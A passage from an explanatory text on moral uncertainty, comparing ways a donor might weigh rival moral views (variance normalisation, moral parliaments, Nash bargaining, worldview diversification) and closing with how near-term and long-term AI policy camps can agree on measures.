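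This works because Ana's and Ben's views differ in only one respect. A shared unit would be harder to find for Ben's view and a view that forbids adding up different people's losses. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think comparisons between theories are often meaningful, but they accept that some theories may have no common unit.

### Giving each view equal influence

When two views have no common unit, the donor might scale them so that neither has an unfair advantage. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating the best available option as equally good on every view and the worst as equally bad. Andrew Sepielli objected that this is arbitrary, since one could equally well equalise the distance between the best option and the average. He also pointed out that theories, unlike people, cannot be treated unfairly. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord accept this as an objection to claims about how much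 is really at stake on each view. But they think that if there is no fact about how two views compare, giving them equal influence is a reasonable way to avoid favouring either.

They prefer to equalise the variance, which measures how widely a view's scores spread around their average. For each view, the donor subtracts the average score from each option's score and divides the difference by the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. She then weights the results by her credences, as before.

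An example shows why they reject Lockhart's method. Someone has 99 per cent credence in a form of utilitarianism on which the worst possible outcome is 10 billion people living in agony, and 1 per cent credence in a view that absolutely forbids lying. Applied across all possible choices, Lockhart's method treats a single lie as being as bad on the absolutist view as those 10 billion lives are on the utilitarian one. Under this method, she may not lie to a murderer even to save her family. Equalising the variance reduces the absolutist view's influence, because that view puts nearly every option at the top or bottom of its scale.

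MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord also give two general arguments for using variance. The first is that a view that ranks every option equally has no influence on a choice, and a view's standard deviation measures how far it is from that indifference. The second draws on the idea of voting power. They show that equalising the variance is the only method under which a tiny rise in credence in a view improves the expected decision, as judged by that view, by the same amount for every view.

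With only A and B available, each view's preferred option scores 1 and the other scores −1, so A wins. But suppose the donor could also leave the money unspent, which scores zero on both views before scaling.

| Option | Ana's view, scaled | Ben's view, scaled | Score at credences of 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.93 | −0.56 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.46 | 1.40 | 0.84 |
| Spend nothing | −1.39 | −0.84 | −1.17 |

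B now wins. Adding an option that nobody wants has changed the decision, because it makes A and B look similar on Ana's view but still far apart on Ben's. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) discuss a remedy, calculating the variance only among options that no alternative beats on every view. This excludes spending nothing, so A wins again. The donor would then have to explain why an option she would never choose should have no effect on the scale, even though it shows that B is much better than nothing on both views.

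Dividing an option into two nearly identical ones can also change the result. In an example from *Moral Uncertainty*, two theories each have a variance of 54 over four options. When one option is split into two that are morally equivalent, the variances rise to 59.2 and 66.2. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord solve this by giving each option a size, so that the two new options share the size of the old one, but somebody has to choose those sizes.

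### Views with enormous stakes

A common scale creates a different problem when much more is at stake on one view than on another. Suppose the donor is almost certain of Ana's view but has a small credence in one that counts 10<sup>16</sup> future lives equally with present ones. On that second view, B scores 10 billion. If both views give a certain death the same value, any credence above 1 in 50 million in the second view is enough to make her choose B. This resembles the fanaticism that can arise within a single moral view, but here the tiny probability is the donor's credence in the view itself.

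An absolute duty can dominate in the other direction. If the donor has some credence in a view on which failing to help present victims of injustice is infinitely wrong, A beats B however small that credence is. But if she also has some credence in a view on which risking extinction is infinitely wrong, both options have an expected choiceworthiness of minus infinity, so the method cannot rank them.

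MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that infinite stakes cause the same trouble when the uncertainty is factual, as with a small chance of an infinitely good heaven. They hope the same solution will work for both problems. They also suggest treating an absolute view as a ranking of options that doesn't measure how much better one is than another, which would stop it from overwhelming the other views. Equalising variance also limits the influence of high-stakes views, but it ignores how much is at stake even when the views share a unit.

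Views on which the options are incomparable can cause similar trouble. Suppose someone is 99.99 per cent sure of utilitarianism and gives the remaining 0.01 per cent to a view on which one person's well-being can't be compared with another's. She can save 100 lives or prevent a different person's headache. One approach is to fill in the missing comparisons in every possible way and choose an option only if it is better each time. But some ways of filling them in give preventing the headache a value of a trillion, so she can't conclude that saving the lives is better. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord avoid this by equalising the variance of the two views, which makes saving the lives the better option however she fills in the comparisons.

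### Following the most probable view

The donor could avoid putting the views on a common scale by acting on the one she finds most likely, a rule called My Favourite Theory. She would choose A because she gives the view that favours it a probability of 0.6 and the other view 0.4.

The rule's result depends on how she counts views. Suppose she becomes unsure of Ana's exact weight and splits her 0.6 equally between weights of 0.10 and 0.11. Ben's view, at 0.4, is now her favourite, so she has to choose B. But A is better at both of Ana's possible weights, so she is still 60 per cent confident that A is the right choice. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman propose treating two theories as one only if you are certain they will never recommend different things. That does not help here, because weights of 0.10 and 0.11 will sometimes lead to different grants.

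She could instead choose the option most likely to be right, which is A however she divides Ana's view. But this rule, like My Favourite Theory, ignores how much is at stake. Under it, she would choose A even if she had 51 per cent credence that A is slightly better and 49 per cent credence that A is a terrible mistake.

Both rules also can't choose a compromise that no view ranks first. Suppose a network of clinics would save 300 people for certain and, by detecting new diseases early, lower the chance of the catastrophe by 0.85 in a million. The clinics score 980 on Ana's view and 7,100 on Ben's. On each view, they rank just below the top option, and their score is far closer to that option's than to the score of the other view's top option.

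Rules that avoid comparing theories can also do badly over several decisions. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson argues that the rule he once favoured can recommend a series of choices that is worse in expectation on every view the person finds plausible. He argues the same of other methods, including variance normalisation.

This can happen when a donor scales each decision separately. Suppose she divides her credence equally between three views and considers three grants. Each grant is a gain of 1 on two views and a loss of 5 on the third, which is a different view each time. Her scaling gives the views equal influence on each decision, so the two on which a grant is a gain outweigh the one on which it is a loss, and she makes all three grants. The result is a net loss of 3 on every view, so making no grants would have been better on all of them.

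### A parliament of moral views

Bostrom (2009) suggested imagining that moral theories send delegates to a parliament, although he called this a metaphor and admitted that it left much undecided. Newberry and Ord (2021) develop the idea in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it, and the delegates negotiate before voting. The donor's parliament would have 60 delegates for Ana's view and 40 for Ben's.

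Under an ordinary majority vote, Ana's delegates could choose A without negotiating. Newberry and Ord therefore propose that the delegates negotiate as if a lottery will decide the outcome, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Without a deal, A would have a 60 per cent chance and B a 40 per cent chance. This lottery is worth 920 on Ana's view and 3,800 on Ben's. The clinics are worth 980 and 7,100, so both groups of delegates have a reason to vote for them.

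The person then adopts the option with the most votes, to prevent a lottery from choosing one with very little support. This would deceive the delegates in a real parliament, but Newberry and Ord can stipulate that imaginary delegates do not know about this step.

They think this approach is better at finding compromises than maximising expected choiceworthiness. On the raw scores, the clinics have an expected choiceworthiness of 3,428, less than B's 3,680, so maximising would not choose them. Someone who thinks the raw scores describe the real stakes can reply that B should win. The compromise is more attractive if the scores have no common unit.

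Newberry and Ord acknowledge that a parliament can contradict itself. Suppose three theories have equal numbers of delegates and rank three options in different orders. Two thirds of the delegates may prefer the first option to the second, two thirds the second to the third, and two thirds the third to the first. If the delegates considered every decision of a lifetime in one session, they would avoid inconsistent choices over time, but nobody could work out the result. The parliament also needs rules for debate and voting, and there is no agreement on which rules are best for real parliaments.

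If A and B are the only options and the donor cannot divide the money, the delegates have nothing to trade. Ana's view wins by 60 votes to 40, just as it would under My Favourite Theory. The approach is more useful when there are several options or decisions.

### Bargaining over shares of the budget

Suppose the donor can divide her money between A and B, and that each option's benefits are proportional to what it receives. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat moral theories as parties to a bargain and use a formula from the mathematician John Nash. For each view, the donor calculates how much better a proposed split is than the breakdown point, which is what would happen if the parties failed to agree. She raises each gain to the power of her credence in that view, multiplies the results and chooses the split with the largest product.

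Let b be the share that goes to B, and let the breakdown point on each view be its worst outcome. For Ana's view that means giving everything to B, and for Ben's it means giving everything to A. The gains are then proportional to 1 − b and b, so the donor maximises

(1 − b)<sup>0.6</sup> × b<sup>0.4</sup>.

The product is largest when 0.6/(1 − b) = 0.4/b, which gives b = 0.4, so B receives 40 per cent of the budget. The two views do not need a common unit, because multiplying all of one view's scores by a thousand would multiply every product by the same factor and leave the best split unchanged.

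However, the result depends on the breakdown point. If failure to agree meant that the money stayed unspent, the product would be

(1,000 − 200b)<sup>0.6</sup> × (1,000 + 7,000b)<sup>0.4</sup>,

which keeps rising until b reaches 1.

| What happens without an agreement | B's share of the budget |
|---|---|
| Each view gets its worst outcome | 40% |
| A lottery gives everything to A with a chance of 0.6 and otherwise to B | 40% |
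| Nobody spends the money | 100% |
| Everything goes to A | 0% |

Ana's view has a weak bargaining position when the alternative is to spend nothing, because on her view B is worth 800 and A is worth only 200 more. The donor would need to be more than 78 per cent confident in Ana's view before any money went to A, and more than 97 per cent confident before all of it did. Two of the common scales produced the same thresholds earlier.

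A foundation may have an obvious default, such as repeating last year's grants, but if that default already favours A or B, it gives that option an advantage unrelated to which moral view is correct. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find no uniquely convincing way to choose the breakdown point.

They also doubt that bargaining captures why people like to divide their donations. If benefits are proportional to the money given, the formula ranks a 60–40 split between A and B equal to a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of giving everything to A and a 40 per cent chance of giving everything to B. Most people who want to support two causes would not be as happy with the lottery.

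Another problem is that the answer depends on how many choices the donor considers together. Suppose the donor will have a second budget of the same size next year, when A will be as effective as before but B will lower the chance of catastrophe by only 1 in 5 million. B will then score 160 on Ana's view and 1,600 on Ben's. If the breakdown point is each view's worst outcome, separate bargains give B 40 per cent of each budget, but a single bargain over both gives B all of the first budget and A all of the second.

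| Arrangement | Loss on Ana's view, compared with always funding A | Loss on Ben's view, compared with always funding B |
|---|---|---|
| 60–40 split in both years | 416 | 4,560 |
| B this year, A next year | 200 | 600 |

The combined bargain is better on both views. The donor can see this by comparing this year's stakes with next year's within each view, without needing a common scale between the views. But a real donor can't consider every future choice at once, and any smaller selection of choices will be somewhat arbitrary. Partly for this reason, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude in their 2019 draft that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. They add that people who worry about domination by high-stakes views have the best case for disagreeing.

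Other philosophers start by dividing the resources. In Plant's *Wheeling and dealing* (2022), imagined representatives of each moral theory receive a share of a person's resources in proportion to her credence in that theory, and then bargain. Lloyd develops a similar theory in which moral views have property rights and can trade or make contracts. The Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* considers the proposal that someone whose moral views disagree only about whether to support global health or future-focused charities should give 60 per cent of her earnings to global health. This approach is easy to apply to money, but harder to apply to a law that a parliament must either pass or reject.

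### Worldview diversification

The best-known practical version of this approach comes from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky called the approach "worldview diversification" in a 2016 essay. He used "worldview" to mean a set of hard-to-settle moral and factual beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. The foundation would put substantial resources behind each worldview it found highly plausible, rather than give everything to the one that seemed best.

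In 2018 Karnofsky expected at least half of the money to go to causes chosen for their effects on the long-term future. He also wanted to reserve some for causes that help people or animals sooner. Coefficient Giving still supports both kinds of work, with programmes in global health and farm animal welfare as well as biosecurity and the risks of advanced AI.

A funder can have reasons to divide its money even if it has a common scale. Karnofsky gave the reason that returns diminish, because the best opportunities within a cause run out as spending grows. Suppose the value of each option rises with the square root of its share of the budget. With the expected scores of 1,000 for A and 3,680 for B, the best division gives A about 7 per cent. To justify giving A much more, the funder would need returns that diminish faster, a different scale or a commitment to give each worldview its own share.

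Fixed shares keep estimates of enormous future value from crowding out spending on present needs. The funder also does not have to revise its whole budget whenever an estimate of d changes. But a funder that kept the same shares every year would miss exchanges that leave every worldview better off, like the one between the two annual budgets. Karnofsky's approach allowed such exchanges when one worldview had an exceptional opportunity.

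The method also requires somebody to decide which worldviews deserve a share and how large each share should be. This is harder because worldviews combine moral and factual beliefs. If new evidence shows that a programme does not work, the funder should usually cut its budget, but it may want to balance a moral objection to the programme against other views. A worldview the funder finds implausible gets no share, however many people hold it. This is a minor problem for someone deciding how to use her own savings, but a serious one for a public body.

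### Agreeing on a policy but not on the reasons

People with different moral views can sometimes agree on what to do without dividing a budget or comparing those views. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein described this in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). For example, some people may want to protect an endangered species for its own sake, and others because they hope it will be a source of medicines. They can support the same law without resolving their deeper disagreement.

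In *Bridging the gap*, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas (2021) apply the idea to AI policy. They argue that people concerned with AI's near-term effects and those concerned with its long-term effects can keep their different perspectives but should cooperate on selected policies that serve both groups. One reason to expect such policies is that the same few companies may be responsible for both present harms and future dangers, so rules that hold them to account could reduce both.

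For example, both the 2023 pause letter and the reply from Gebru, Bender and their co-authors supported watermarks for synthetic media. Someone worried about present fraud and someone worried about AI-driven political collapse can both want people to know when a machine has made an image.

Their aims conflict over how much developers should publish. The same reply called for companies to disclose their training data and the design of their models, which would help outsiders find bias and copied work. But Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that openness about the science and code of advanced AI could intensify competition between developers and leave them less time for safety. For someone who puts catastrophe first, publishing the design of the most advanced systems may therefore increase the main danger.

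A law could require companies to show their designs to a regulator in confidence. That would keep the designs from competitors but also prevent independent researchers and affected communities from checking them. The two sides might agree that companies should disclose the training data of a hiring tool and still disagree about whether they should disclose the design of a system that can do AI research.

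Agreements of this kind work best when supporting one aim takes little away from the other. They help much less when resources are scarce. Suppose both sides support a new law that creates ten inspector posts. Someone still has to decide how many inspectors will examine hiring software and how many will test whether advanced systems can escape control.
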